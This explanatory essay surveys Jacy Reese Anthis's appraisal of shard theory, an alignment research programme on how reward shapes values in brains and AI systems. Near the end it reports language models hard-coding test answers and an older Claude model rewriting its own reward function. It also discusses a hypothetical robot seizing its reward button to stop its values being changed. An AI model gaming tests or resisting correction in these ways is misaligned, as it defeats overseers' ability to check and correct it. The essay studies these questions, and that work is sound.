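# Jacy Reese Anthis's appraisal of shard theory as hunch, question, theory and insight

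## What shard theory claimed when Anthis read it

Shard theory is a research programme in AI alignment about how reward during learning shapes the values of humans and AI systems. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who began it in 2022, proposed that a learner develops many partial goals, or "shards", and that each shard steers decisions mainly in situations like those where reward built it up.

On 16 November 2022 Jacy Reese Anthis, who had no part in the shard theory programme, posted *Unpacking "Shard Theory" as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight* on LessWrong, a web forum that carries much informal alignment research. Anthis had read several shard theory posts and reported finding the details interesting but not quite seeing the big picture, so the commentary divides the programme into the four parts named in its title. LessWrong's index page, *Shard Theory*, lists the commentary as a two-minute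 read and Pope and Turner's main essay as a 24-minute read.

Anthis researches machine learning and how people interact with AI, with a special interest in "digital minds", and co-founded the Sentience Institute, a research organisation. In 2022 Anthis was a doctoral student in sociology and statistics at the University of Chicago. Anthis's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists a first degree in neuroscience and time in a cognitive neuroscience laboratory. This background is relevant because shard theory rests on claims about the brain.

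Pope was then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University. Worry about where AI development was heading by default had drawn Pope to alignment, according to the university's *The conscience of AI* (2024). Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley and later joined Google DeepMind. Turner's earlier work included theorems about when AI systems would tend to seek power, according to MATS's profile *Alex Turner*. Pope and Turner wrote the twelve-post sequence *Shard Theory* (2022) with Charles Foster and Logan Smith. The sequence began in July 2022, and its sixth post is the main essay.

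### Alignment, reward and credit

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a working definition of alignment as ensuring that an AI system behaves as intended. A common fuller definition also includes the system's goals and values. Current research mostly leaves those aside because scientists still have little idea what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. Shard theory is an attempt to address this neglected part of the definition.

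Shard theory relies mainly on reinforcement learning. A learner acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely, in similar situations, to rerun the computations that led to the reward. In an AI system, the learner is often a policy network, a neural network that takes in a situation and outputs a probability for each available action.

The hard part is working out what earned the reward. A chess player who wins after sixty moves cannot tell from the win alone which moves led to it. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) defines this credit assignment problem as determining how much each action contributed to an outcome, and traces it to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. The problem also arises inside the learner. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates the question of which past action mattered from that of which network parameters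 deserve the credit or blame. Shard theory depends on both questions because it concerns which computations inside a head grow stronger, and two people can perform the same rewarded act for different reasons.

### Three assumptions about the brain

The main essay, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, appeared on 4 September 2022 and is almost entirely about people. Pope and Turner reasoned that humans are the only general intelligences known to develop values that humans can live with, so anyone who wants to produce such values in a machine should learn how they form in humans.

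They suppose that genes may fix the overall layout of the cortex, the large outer part of the brain, but that its local wiring starts out more or less random and experience has to build most of its circuits. Researchers find it hard to locate the concept of a tree in a trained neural network. It would be similarly hard for genes to specify the location of the concept of death, which will probably not form at the same place in every brain. Genes therefore cannot create a fear of death simply by wiring a detector for thoughts of death to an alarm.

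For more on this assumption, the essay points to Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who writes about neuroscience. In the January 2026 revision of *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes estimates that more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume is useless to the organism until it learns. The main exceptions are the brainstem and the hypothalamus. Byrnes does not consider this a blank slate, because the learning algorithms, the large-scale wiring diagram and settings such as how fast each region learns are all innate. Byrnes is not sure whether neuroscientists at large would accept the hypothesis. Pope and Turner were more confident, and described all three of their assumptions as pretty mainstream.

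An obvious objection comes from behaviour genetics. One reader pointed out under the essay that twin studies attribute part of the variation in people's attitudes and biases to their genes, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote a full critique about heritability that October. The reply to the reader was that mathematical ability is heritable too, though the genome presumably contains no mathematics. Genes could affect how a region learns, or how its neurons first connect, without specifying what it will learn. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the first assumption hard to refute with heritability figures alone, because so many of them would be compatible with it.

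Pope and Turner's second assumption is that the brain learns by prediction. It constantly predicts what it will sense and think next, compares the prediction with what happens, and adjusts. On their account, this builds a world model, an internal picture of what is where and what leads to what. Their third assumption is that the brain also does reinforcement learning. Hard-wired circuits in the brainstem and midbrain issue reward, which forms the brain's values by strengthening the thoughts and mental routines that led to it.

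Pope and Turner use "value" unusually broadly, to mean any contextual influence on decision-making. Their examples include wanting to see a friend and the urge a hungry person feels on passing a donut. They admit that few people would list donuts among their values and suggest speaking of a "donut shard" instead. A shard is the set of computations that grew out of similar past reinforcement and become active in certain contexts. "Context" includes the state of the mind as well as the surroundings. A circuit fires in response to signals from the rest of the brain, so remembering a friend can activate it as well as seeing one.

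The two definitions differ slightly, since one names an influence and the other names the machinery that exerts it, but readers soon treated them as the same. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice that borrows the essay's title, describes values as contextual influences and puts "shards" in brackets after them. In its example, a friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as the decision to meet or to tell a joke. Over time, a "friendship-shard" forms that inclines the person to spend time with the friend when the friend is near. Anthis also equated value with shard and found the definition unintuitively broad.

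### The baby and the juice pouch

Pope and Turner explain how a shard grows with a story about a baby and a pouch of apple juice. They warn that the story is speculation and that they have dropped the hedges for brevity. They suppose that the genes specify one simple circuit, which has no concept of juice but issues reward when a hungry baby's taste buds register sugar.

At first the baby has almost no world model. She happens to pick up a pouch within reach and sip from it, the sugar circuit fires, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that produced the sip. After enough repetitions, she reflexively moves her arm towards a pouch when it is in the middle of her visual field. If the pouch is behind her, she doesn't reach for it, because nothing in view triggers the reflex.

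Meanwhile, through prediction, she has built a rough model of the room and can now represent the juice as behind her. One day she happens to turn around. Seeing the pouch triggers the old reflex, and she gets sugar. This time the turn gets credit along with the grab, and she turned while her world model placed the juice behind her. After enough repetitions, a belief about where the juice is can start the sequence, which previously only the sight of it could do.

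Planning comes next. The baby has already learned to predict what her own movements bring about, so a computation like "if this movement would bring a pouch into view, make it" needs little new machinery, and reward will strengthen it. By this stage other shards have been growing too, perhaps one for the company of a friendly adult. A baby who turns to the juice, then to the adult, then back to the juice reaches neither, so learning favours whatever lets her settle on one plan.

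Pope and Turner call this process "bidding". When the juice-shard is active, it raises the chance that she will adopt a plan that ends in drinking juice, according to her world model, and it may lower the chance of the alternatives. They don't explain how the brain combines the bids, only that the plan has to come out coherent "somehow". One reader noticed that neuroscience already had a candidate mechanism, described in Stephan Guyenet's *The Hungry Brain*. Regions of a lamprey's brain each put forward one behaviour, such as fleeing or mating, with a strength that depends on the circumstances, and a structure called the striatum lets the strongest through. The resemblance makes bidding more believable, though it also makes that part of the theory less new.

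Pope and Turner also explain why the baby comes to want juice rather than reward, even though she learned through reward. Credit assignment can strengthen the computations that led her to the pouch just before the sugar arrived, and those were about where the pouch was and how to reach it. A computation of the form "if this leads to sugar-reward, do it" played no part in the episode, so it isn't strengthened.

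The resulting shard favours plans in which the baby drinks juice. It doesn't particularly favour stimulating the sugar circuit with an electrode, a kind of short cut that alignment researchers call wireheading. An adult who likes juice and thinks the matter through will predict that she would drink less of it if she were wireheaded, so her juice-shard counts against the electrode. Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory: An Overview*, similarly explained that most people avoid heroin, despite knowing how strongly it would activate their reward circuitry, because they foresee that their other values would fare badly afterwards.

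The same point holds for artificial networks, and there the mathematics is short. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods for training a policy network, each update has the form

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇θ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, α for the size of the learning step, R for the total reward that followed, and π(a | s) for the probability the network gave to action a in situation s. The gradient term is the direction to change the parameters to make the action more likely, and R multiplies that change. The network need not receive reward as an input, and the formula doesn't require the trained network to represent reward, let alone pursue it.

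The formula doesn't prevent that either. Turner had illustrated the argument in July 2022 with a person eating pizza, and allowed that someone who sits down thinking "this is going to be so rewarding" will have that thought strengthened. Which thoughts get strengthened depends on which are present when reward arrives. For a baby, or for a network that starts from random parameters, thoughts about reward plausibly come late. Language models are a harder case, because they learn from vast amounts of human text before any reinforcement learning begins. Turner conceded in 2025 that he had not understood this when he wrote, and that such training could make thoughts about reward available from the start.

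The juice story depends mostly on credit assignment, which is also where shard theory had least to offer. Udell, whose version uses a lollipop instead of juice, guessed at a crude rule that strengthens whatever computations ran in the last thirty seconds and were not running just before. Such a rule would also strengthen many computations that hadn't helped get the sugar, and Udell expected a young learner to pick up many proxies for sugar, such as bright red discs. Yet people get better with age at recognizing which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long after the event. Udell called this probably the largest human phenomenon for which shard theory had no tidy story. Pope and Turner simply supposed that people progress from a crude rule to a cleverer one. They also admitted that they did not know how a hard-wired circuit could punish someone for an embarrassing text message,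 which the genome could not have specified in advance.

*Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* (2024), a later comparison of the theory with psychology, found that its emphasis on context fits well with conditioning, in which an animal learns to link a cue or an act with what follows it. It also faulted the theory for leaving out top-down influences in the brain, which may make the learning of values less local than the juice story implies. The criticism is fair because every step in that story depends on what the baby was doing moments before.

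### Three uses of one name

Turner took the word "shard" from the phrase "shard of desire" in an old essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field, and suggested it to Pope. By September 2022 people were using "shard theory" to mean several things, and Pope and Turner distinguished these meanings in an appendix.

They distinguished the shard theory of human values, which is the account of the brain and the baby, from a shard "paradigm", "theory" or "frame" of AI alignment. The frame is used to analyse how values will form in deep learning and to try to establish the properties of that process. People had also begun to use "shard theory" to mean lessons learned from thinking about human values or from applying the frame to alignment. Anthis quotes their objection that this last use was ambiguous; they preferred to say "insights from shard theory".

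The essay sets out only the account of human values in full. A reader who asked how any of it helped with alignment was told that Pope and Turner had deliberately left that subject for later posts. On 6 October, less than six weeks before Anthis's commentary appeared, Turner published a first attempt, a sketch of how one might train an AI system to value diamonds.

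## The four parts, and the dispute over what the name covers

Anthis arranged the four parts as a sequence. The Shard Hunch is the intuition that the human brain is a good place to look for ways to align AI. It motivates the Shard Question, which is how the brain ensures alignment with its own values and how that knowledge could help align an AI system with its designers' values. Shard Theory, with capitals, is the developing answer to the first half of that question. Shard Insight is whatever people can apply from the Theory to AI systems, so it should answer the second half.

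Anthis treated the question as a separate part because alignment researchers had no agreed formal statement of the alignment problem. It was therefore unclear what it would mean to "solve" it before anyone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Anthis suspected that, for any proposed solution, perhaps a tenth or more of the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for alignment research, would think it posed the problem the wrong way.

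### Why neuroscientists don't wirehead

Anthis pointed to a passage in Turner's *Looking Back on My Alignment PhD* (2022), an essay mostly about Turner's mistakes as a student, as the clearest statement of the Shard Hunch. Pope had come to Turner a few months earlier with what Pope called a new alignment paradigm. The paradigm grew out of questions such as why neuroscientists don't wirehead themselves. They understand the brain's reward circuits better than almost anyone, yet they still care about their families and their research. Designers would like an AI system to behave the same way once it understands how its own reward works.

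Evolution is unlikely to have prepared people directly for wireheading with electrodes. Early humans had psychoactive drugs and masturbation, which are somewhat similar, but no electrodes. An evolved aversion to tampering with one's own reward would have had to carry over to a situation very different from any in which it arose. Pope wondered how evolution could have found a method that generalised so well. Pope and Turner later concluded that people need no special aversion, because the values they already have count against wireheading, as the juice-shard does.

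The example assumes a good deal. Neuroscientists have other reasons to avoid electrodes, such as the need for brain surgery, and many people do become addicted to drugs. Turner agrees that some people care about reward for its own sake. The fact to be explained is therefore a tendency with many exceptions, though designers would be glad to get even that from an AI system.

Within days, Turner's gut feeling was that Pope was broadly correct. Turner saw about a 5 per cent chance that this line of thinking was a direct and reasonably short path to solving alignment, though Turner's confidence in the theory itself was higher. Turner reasoned that even this chance justified drawing attention to the idea quickly, at a roughly 95 per cent risk of looking a little silly. An older habit would have been to work out the missing parts first. This helps explain why Anthis found a programme that already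 had a name and a series of posts, but a big picture that was hard to see.

### Whether brains are aligned with anything

Anthis's post drew nine comments, and more than half of them concerned the Shard Question. A user called Shmi, whose exchange with Anthis appears in *All of Jacy Reese Anthis's Comments + Replies*, objected that the question assumes the brain ensures alignment with its values, when perhaps it only puts together an illusion of values from its various shards. Shmi argued that a person's values are independent at best and often contradictory, and that their apparent coherence is a rationalisation. This conflict can be serious, as when some addicts take drugs they don't want to be on, but it is more often mild, as when Shmi wrote forum comments instead of doing paid work.

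Anthis answered that it depends on which values one has in mind. A brain that craves sugar is misaligned by an evolutionary standard such as reproduction, but if the craving is one of the person's values, the brain serves it rather well. Anthis also asked what would make the synthesis an illusion. People mostly function without constant insanity or paralysis, and many alignment researchers would be happy to achieve that much with a machine. One of them, Nate Soares, had recently described the frontier of the field as working out how to point an AGI at anything at all. Anthis's own example was filling a container with water. Humans can do this, but Mickey Mouse, as the sorcerer's apprentice in *Fantasia*, couldn't do it by magic without causing a flood.

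When Shmi pressed the point about conflict, Anthis replied that different values often lead to the same behavior. For example, wanting enjoyable experiences and wanting to satisfy hunger both lead to tasty meals. Alignment can't require the complete satisfaction of every value, because that is almost always impossible. A rigorous theory of values would have to explain addiction and procrastination, but neither shows that brains are unaligned.

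Anthis is right that conflicting values don't rule out alignment, but the sugar example raises a harder problem that the answer leaves open. In the first half of the Shard Question, the brain is aligned with its own values, while in the second half an AI system has to be aligned with somebody else's. An AI system could pursue its own values with perfect consistency and still be a disaster for its designers. To learn from the human case, we need something in it that corresponds to the designers. The natural candidate is evolution, but people who use contraception are not well aligned with it.

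Another reply in the thread partly fixed this by replacing the word "values" with what it stood for. The question became how the genome, in a setting like modern Western culture, reliably produces "friendship-shards", the influences on decisions that lead people to help their friends and family. CHAI's story of the smiling friend is one possible answer.

The reworded question must have an answer, because most people do come to care about their friends. The rewording also makes the comparison with AI clearer. Genes help set up the learning process but don't determine what a particular person will learn, much as designers choose a network's architecture and rewards without knowing what it will learn. But the question now covers only values that turned out well. Anyone who hopes to copy the process would also need to explain where cruelty comes from, which is an equally well-defined question.

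### Reward as a training signal

Anthis left the contents of the last two parts as placeholders, A, B and C for Shard Theory and X, Y and Z for Shard Insight. The examples of A, B and C were the three assumptions about the brain in the main essay. They are an odd choice to represent the theory, because Pope and Turner had taken them from neuroscience and thought them mainstream. Their own contribution was the account of how shards grow and bid for control. The assumptions alone also don't answer the first half of the Shard Question, since a brain that satisfied all three could still learn almost any values.

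For X and Y, Anthis chose the arguments of two posts about reward and the genome. The Alignment Forum's index of the sequence lists Turner as the sole author of both and places them before the main essay. The parts therefore follow a logical order rather than the order of publication.

Anthis's X is the argument of Turner's *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), which also underlies the story of the baby who comes to want juice. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. He thought very capable systems trained by reinforcement learning generally wouldn't become reward optimizers, though many people expected them to.

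Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is presumably processing the rubbish and the bin at the time, so the reward strengthens computations about them. Later the robot learns what the button does and considers pressing it. It predicts that doing so would reinforce button-pressing, and that it would then stop clearing up rubbish. Its existing computations favour futures in which the rubbish is in the bin, so it doesn't press the button. Pope added that the robot might still want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its values. It would then be seeking power rather than reward, which is still worrying.

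Turner also answered two arguments for the opposite view. One relies on theorems that certain learning algorithms converge on the policy that earns the most reward. Value iteration, for example, estimates how good each state is and passes high values back to the states that lead there. If an extremely rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, its value would eventually spread back to the agent's current state, and the agent would travel to the drug. Turner replied that the conditions of such theorems don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon die.

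The other argument is that training selects for high reward and so should produce systems that pursue reward. But evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce animals that pursue genetic fitness. Training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies it in training, such as rubbish in bins. So it doesn't follow that trained systems will pursue reward, though this doesn't settle which of the many accompanying goals a system will learn.

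Turner also concluded that designers should think of reward as something that changes the network, though they usually treat it as a score for how good an outcome is. Turner therefore advised them to ask which computations their rewards will strengthen, instead of looking for an objective that would be safe for a system to maximise. This is the kind of practical lesson Anthis wanted from Shard Insight.

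The argument doesn't cover every kind of reinforcement learning. Turner excluded AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, and in September 2023 added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. These methods, which include REINFORCE, adjust the policy directly and don't need to plan with a learned model of the environment. Turner suspected that the most important factor is how much of a system's computation goes into searching for good actions while it runs. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, cites an objection by the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Both could be right if that range lies outside the methods Turner had in mind. The essay's importance would then depend on which methods developers use.

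Turner's later review of the essay discusses how language models often cheat in training, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers to the tests that check their programs. Turner classes this as finding an unintended way to do the task rather than pursuing the reward signal itself. As evidence on the latter, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to nudge an older Claude model, step by step, towards rewriting its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

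One experiment on an older model is weak evidence for a claim about reinforcement learning in general. Turner also accepts that different motives can produce identical behaviour, so behavioural tests may not distinguish them. Since 2022, Turner has come to see direct pursuit of reward as more likely, partly because language models learn from human text that clever AIs always chase reward. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously. Disproving this would require a published result showing a system that tries to influence the reward signal and prefers reward to task completion more than 70 per cent of the time across diverse tasks.

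### Concepts the genome can't find

Anthis's Y comes from Turner's *Human Values & Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome* (2022), which applies the point about the fear of death much more widely. Turner argued that if genes can't locate the concept of death in the brain, they also can't detect thoughts about cheating on a partner, scams, other people's status or wireheading. Genes can use the senses, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places. They could specify a crude detector for cute faces and connect it to reward. People's more abstract values would then have to develop from simple circuits like this one and from learning.

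Concepts might still form in predictable positions relative to one another, with edges in one region, shapes in the next and people somewhere beyond. Turner replied that the brain of someone born blind develops a very different layout, so a circuit that relied on finding the concept of a person in the usual place would miss it. If that circuit were an important cause of caring about others, people born blind would lack that care, which they plainly have.

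Commenters on LessWrong's copy of *Human Values and Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome* suggested other ways evolution could have specified goals. One observed that organisms regulated hunger and avoided danger long before they had complex brains. Evolution, on this view, could have expressed goals through the internal signals of the older systems that did this, and left the brain to learn what satisfies them. Someone replied that they accepted this in general but didn't see how it would make love for one's family any easier to specify.

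Another commenter described "proxy matching", in which a simple inborn circuit roughly tracks the right learned concept during a critical period, after which the concept takes over. Imprinting, by which a young bird learns to follow its mother, would be an example. Neither route needs the concept to be at a fixed location in the brain, so both could work even if Turner is right that the wiring is unpredictable.

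Turner's original essay gave less than a 4 per cent chance that evolution had found a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people. After a conversation with Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, Turner put the chance that genes reach several interesting mental events at about 8 per cent, then lowered it to 3 per cent in August 2022. In October 2024 Turner raised it to 30 per cent, because researchers had developed gradient routing, a training technique that steers what a network learns from chosen data into a chosen part of the network. Genes might do something similar in the cortex, but Turner doesn't know whether they do. The argument is therefore much less secure than it looked when Anthis read it.

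It is also an awkward example of Shard Insight, because it is a claim about brains. By its subject it belongs with Shard Theory, and it follows fairly directly from the assumption that experience builds most of the brain's circuits. Its connection to AI comes in an appendix, where Turner sets out three possibilities, at least one of which must be true:

- Finding concepts inside a learned world model is a solvable problem for AI, and the genome solved it.
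- The genome solved it in a way that AI designers can't copy.
- The genome can't directly reach most of the concepts that matter.

Turner favoured the last and called it potentially enormous news for alignment, but deferred the reasons to future essays. One implication is that if people come to care about others without an inborn circuit that locates the concept of a person, designers may not need to locate that concept in an AI system either. This would count as an insight in Anthis's sense.

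One reader preferred the second possibility. Genes could pick out a concept by a handful of examples that it has to fit, much as one might search a finished brain for the neuron that responds most strongly to ten pictures of trees. Such matching might work in humans but fail in a far more capable AI system with strange concepts of its own, which is where designers would most need it. Turner thought the genome might work this way but considered it unlikely.

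The reward essay has the opposite problem as an example. It gives direct advice about AI, but that advice follows from how policy-gradient training works and would still hold if all three assumptions about the brain were false.

Pope later gave an example that fits the description better, in an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast about alignment research. Pope compared aligning an AI system with copying a painting. A photograph gives the more exact copy if one knows everything about the painting that needs recording. Human values may have aspects that nobody knows to record, which is a reason to reproduce the process that formed the values instead. This is a lesson for AI drawn from how people learn, but applying it requires designers to understand the process well enough to reproduce it.

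### What counts as shard theory

Anthis also misread what Pope and Turner meant the name "shard theory" to cover. They had objected to applying it to every related insight, and Anthis concluded that they excluded AI alignment itself. Anthis expected this to confuse people because alignment was so central to the project.

Turner replied that they hadn't meant to imply this. The essay's appendix had used "the shard frame of AI alignment" to mean a shard theory of AI, alongside the shard theory of human values, and it included insights about alignment. Turner had wanted to set apart work like the reward essay, which explains something general about alignment without necessarily predicting that a policy network will contain separate influences active in different contexts. By that standard, Anthis's X is related to shard theory but isn't a prediction of it, which supports Anthis's decision to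 give insights their own part.

The correction also shows that the four-part division has no place for a theory of how values form in artificial networks. Such a theory is not an account of the brain, as Shard Theory is, or a lesson drawn from one, as Shard Insight is. Researchers can test it directly on networks. It could be true even if genes specify far more of the cortex than Pope and Turner supposed, although evidence about people would still be relevant.

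Other descriptions did little to clarify what the name covers. CHAI's October 2022 notice presented shard theory as a theory of human values. Udell's August 2022 overview on LessWrong defined the programme as an attempt to explain how the learned values of reinforcement-learning agents depend on what they are rewarded for, which covers both humans and machines. LessWrong's wiki entry describes shard theory as including both an approach to explaining human values and a scheme for alignment.

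Anthis asked Turner which of the two theories "shard theory" referred to, and offered to add a correction to the post if it was the theory of AI or both. Turner answered that it unfortunately depended on context. If Turner spoke of "working on shard theory today", colleagues would correctly take this to mean the theory of AI. "The shard theory posts" meant both theories, and a statement that shard theory predicts something about humans meant the theory of human values. Turner admitted that this explanation was still somewhat ambiguous.

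## Anthis's verdict that shard theory was a language, and Turner's partial agreement

Anthis was used to "theory" meaning a falsifiable generalisation of data, a claim that goes beyond existing observations and that new ones could refute. Scientists typically state a theory early in a paper, as a sentence, a list, an equation or a diagram. It need not be precise. Anthis's examples range from Newton's three laws of motion to the philosopher Keith Frankish's view that consciousness is an illusion. This standard is generous, since it is hard to think of an experiment that would refute Frankish's view.

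Anthis thought shard theory was not yet a theory. He considered the research to be at a very early stage, and Pope and Turner seemed to him to be mostly developing a language in which someone could later state a theory. They also called their work a "paradigm" and a "frame", and Anthis thought both words fitted better than "theory", though he found "language" more specific. A month earlier, CHAI had called the essay a theory without reservation and said it started from neuroscientific theories of prediction and reinforcement. Those neuroscientific theories may well be falsifiable, but Anthis doubted whether Pope and Turner had yet added a falsifiable claim of their own.

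Anthis extended the doubt to alignment research in general, asking what theories in the field should aim for without an agreed statement of the alignment problem. One could instead define success for a world in which AGI already exists, for instance by setting a threshold for how much of what people value has to survive. Anthis thought such definitions less controversial but less useful, and people still disagree about them. Some want to keep human values as close as possible to their current path, while others consider that aim false or confused.

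A field like this can reasonably work on a shared vocabulary first. But the worry applies mainly to the AI half of the programme. Children already exist, so an account of how they come to care about their friends can be wrong whatever alignment turns out to mean.

### Notation and claims in causality research

Anthis compared shard theory to Donald Rubin's potential outcomes and Judea Pearl's directed acyclic graphs, two languages that statisticians and computer scientists use to reason about causes. These languages let researchers clearly state theories about what causes what, but are not such theories themselves.

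Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a pill relieves headaches. For each person, Y(1) is how bad the headache would be an hour after taking the pill, and Y(0) is how bad it would be without it. The pill's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can both take the pill and not take it, so the researcher observes only one of these numbers and has to estimate the average effect by comparing groups of people. Using this notation doesn't commit the researcher to any claim about pills. The researcher can use it to state that the pill does nothing for anyone, which is Y(1) = Y(0) for every person, and can just as easily use it to deny that.

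Pearl's graphs use arrows for direct causes. In the graph A→B→C, let A be rain, B a wet road and C a skidding car. The graph has no arrow from A to C, so it represents the claim that rain causes skids only by making the road wet. With the usual assumption that no hidden factor influences more than one of the three, the probabilities then factor as

P(A, B, C) = P(A) · P(B | A) · P(C | B)

and it follows that P(C | A, B) = P(C | B). In words, A and C are independent given B: once we know that the road is wet, learning that it rained tells us nothing more about skids.

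That is an empirical claim and could easily be false. If cars skid on 10 per cent of the days when a cleaning lorry has wetted the road, they should also skid on 10 per cent of the days when rain has wetted it. If the second figure is 20 per cent, the graph is wrong. Rain may also make it harder to see, in which case the graph needs an arrow from A to C. But with that arrow, the graph no longer implies that any of the three variables are independent, so no set of frequencies could contradict it.

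A researcher can therefore use the same notation to make a risky claim or an empty one, depending on which arrows they leave out. By analogy, talk of shards becomes a theory once somebody specifies which shards a given history of reward will not produce.

### Sunflowers, pigeons and rats

Pope and Turner knew that their theory had to exclude something. To show that it did, they invented a claim that people reliably become more timid and easier to sell things to when surrounded by tall sunflowers. They looked for a history of reinforcement that could have produced a "sunflower-timidity-shard". People may have pleasant associations with sunflowers, but nothing in those associations rewards timidity. They concluded that the shard doesn't exist and the claim is false.

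One reader objected that a shard linking nature with timidity could have grown from other pleasant things that sunflowers resemble, such as calm countryside and places that are not school or work. The response was to ask how exactly that history would produce timidity. That is the right question, but the theory had no rule for answering it. The example is also too easy, because hardly anyone would have believed the claim about sunflowers anyway. A better test would be a claim that rival theories accept and shard theory rejects.

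Most of the essay's other examples explain things that psychologists already knew. For example, many people would take $500 today over $505 tomorrow, yet prefer $505 in 366 days to $500 in 365. Pope and Turner suggested that immediate and distant payments activate different shards, but admitted that they couldn't satisfactorily explain why, so their explanation does little more than redescribe the finding.

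A reader tried to derive a test from shard theory. Children who grew up with adults who kept their promises should be more willing to wait for a larger reward, because promised rewards have reliably arrived. But psychologists already explain some children's patience by their trust in adults, as the reader noted, so confirming this prediction would not favour shard theory over that explanation.

Another reader asked for falsifiable predictions. The reply was that the theory is best falsified through its assumptions, and would fail, for example, if the brain didn't do reinforcement learning. Experiments on the theory as a whole are difficult because a person's shards depend so sensitively on their history, and different histories could produce many different arrangements of values. According to the reply, shard theory does not rule out "wide swaths of values or actions", and shouldn't, given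 how widely people's values range. This comes close to conceding Anthis's point, since Pope and Turner had taken the assumptions from others.

Some evidence did count against the theory, though. The essay explains the sunk cost fallacy, the reluctance to abandon a course of action one has already put effort into, partly by the way shards activate. While writing, Pope and Turner found an experiment on sunk costs in pigeons in which the result of one condition seemed to contradict this explanation. They reported it and suggested that the literature on biases is so large and varied that probably no theory fits all of it, or that they might have analysed the experiment wrongly.

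A commenter raised two harder cases. Pregnancy hormones lead a first-time mother to groom and look after her young immediately, and rats that lack salt are drawn to signals of extremely salty water. In both cases, the animal seems to want something before reward has taught it to. Shard theory's side replied that a version relying only on prediction and reinforcement "loses points" on both, and that theories with more inborn machinery predicted them better.

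If shard theory were only a language, evidence from rats couldn't count against it. So by Anthis's standard the programme contained some theory, at least about humans and other animals. But that theory was stated so loosely that even its proponents couldn't tell whether the pigeon result contradicted it or only their analysis.

### Miller's heritability figures

In an October 2022 critique, Geoffrey Miller treated shard theory as falsifiable and tried to show that its first assumption, that experience builds most of the brain's circuits, was false. He saw it as a relatively "blank slate" theory that leaves too little to the genes. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a trait that genetic differences account for, on a scale from 0 to 1. Miller cited a 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found that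 the average heritability was 0.49 and that growing up in the same family typically had a negligible effect. Political values had a heritability of about 0.4, and Miller listed studies that found moral, religious and even food preferences heritable too.

The defenders replied that Miller had misunderstood the assumption, which the essay had limited to local wiring from the start. The assumption allows inborn reward circuits to differ between people, between the sexes and over a lifetime. One commenter gave the example of sex drive, which rises at puberty through development rather than learning. This view would also explain why values are heritable. Someone whose reward circuits respond strongly to novelty will have a different history of reinforcement from a more cautious sibling, and may come to love travel without a gene for travelling.

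Miller's own account of behaviour genetics also weakens the objection. Miller wrote that the field explains variation between people and was never about the mechanisms by which traits develop. A heritability of 0.4 for political values shows that genes matter, but not whether they wire in an opinion or alter what a person finds rewarding.

This defence, like the earlier reply about twin studies, leaves the assumption hard to refute with heritability figures. Refuting it would take evidence about circuits, such as a newborn animal responding to an abstract category it has had no chance to learn. Even that might not refute the theory. A reply to Miller on behalf of the programme said the first assumption was not essential to the account of how shards form, although its failure would be a reason to trust that account less.

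Miller also argued from animal behaviour that evolution can build in something like a fear of death, since jumping spiders have extra eyes that detect predators approaching from behind. Turner agreed that evolution shapes such responses but denied that genes can specify a circuit that fires only when a person thinks about death. In his hypothetical example, adult frogs learn that a certain undercurrent is deadly, but it has no visible sign for an inborn detector to use. Frogs might never evolve to avoid it, and biologists, seeing frogs well adapted to many other dangers, wouldn't notice the failure.

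The frog example is a good answer to Miller because it shows that a long list of successful adaptations doesn't prove that evolution can reach every concept. It also means that those adaptations can't support Turner's view. If we would observe the same adaptations whether Miller or Turner is right, this part of the dispute needs a different kind of evidence.

### Christiano's reply on reward

Anthis's evidence for the verdict was the exchange between Turner and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training language models on human feedback. Turner had argued that trained systems do not come to pursue reward. Anthis read the exchange more as an attempt to work out the most useful way to define words like "reward" and "optimization", with some talking past each other, than as claim and counter-claim.

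Christiano mainly argued that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to earn more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete its task. The two strategies lead to different actions when the reward signal is imperfect, as when a trainer rewards a cleaning robot that has only hidden the rubbish. Over time, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, should therefore favour the pursuit of reward. Christiano also considered humans weak evidence for Turner's view, because much more goes on in a human brain than reinforcement learning.

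Turner answered that Christiano had given a reason to expect an outcome but not a "mechanistic" explanation, which would trace the chain of causes leading to it. This sounds like a dispute over words, and others in the discussion thought so too. One said that whether to call reward an "objective" was purely a matter of terminology. Another wanted to stop talking about what "the agent" optimises and instead distinguish what the training algorithm optimises from what the trained policy does.

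But part of the disagreement would remain whatever words they used. Turner imagined an agent that had learned to seek raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and that now faced a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. A clever enough agent would foresee that the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker, which would gather fewer raspberries, so it might stay out of the maze. Another participant objected that an agent able to foresee this would also foresee the larger reward, and bet that EfficientZero, an existing system that plans with a learned model of its environment, would go for the blueberry.

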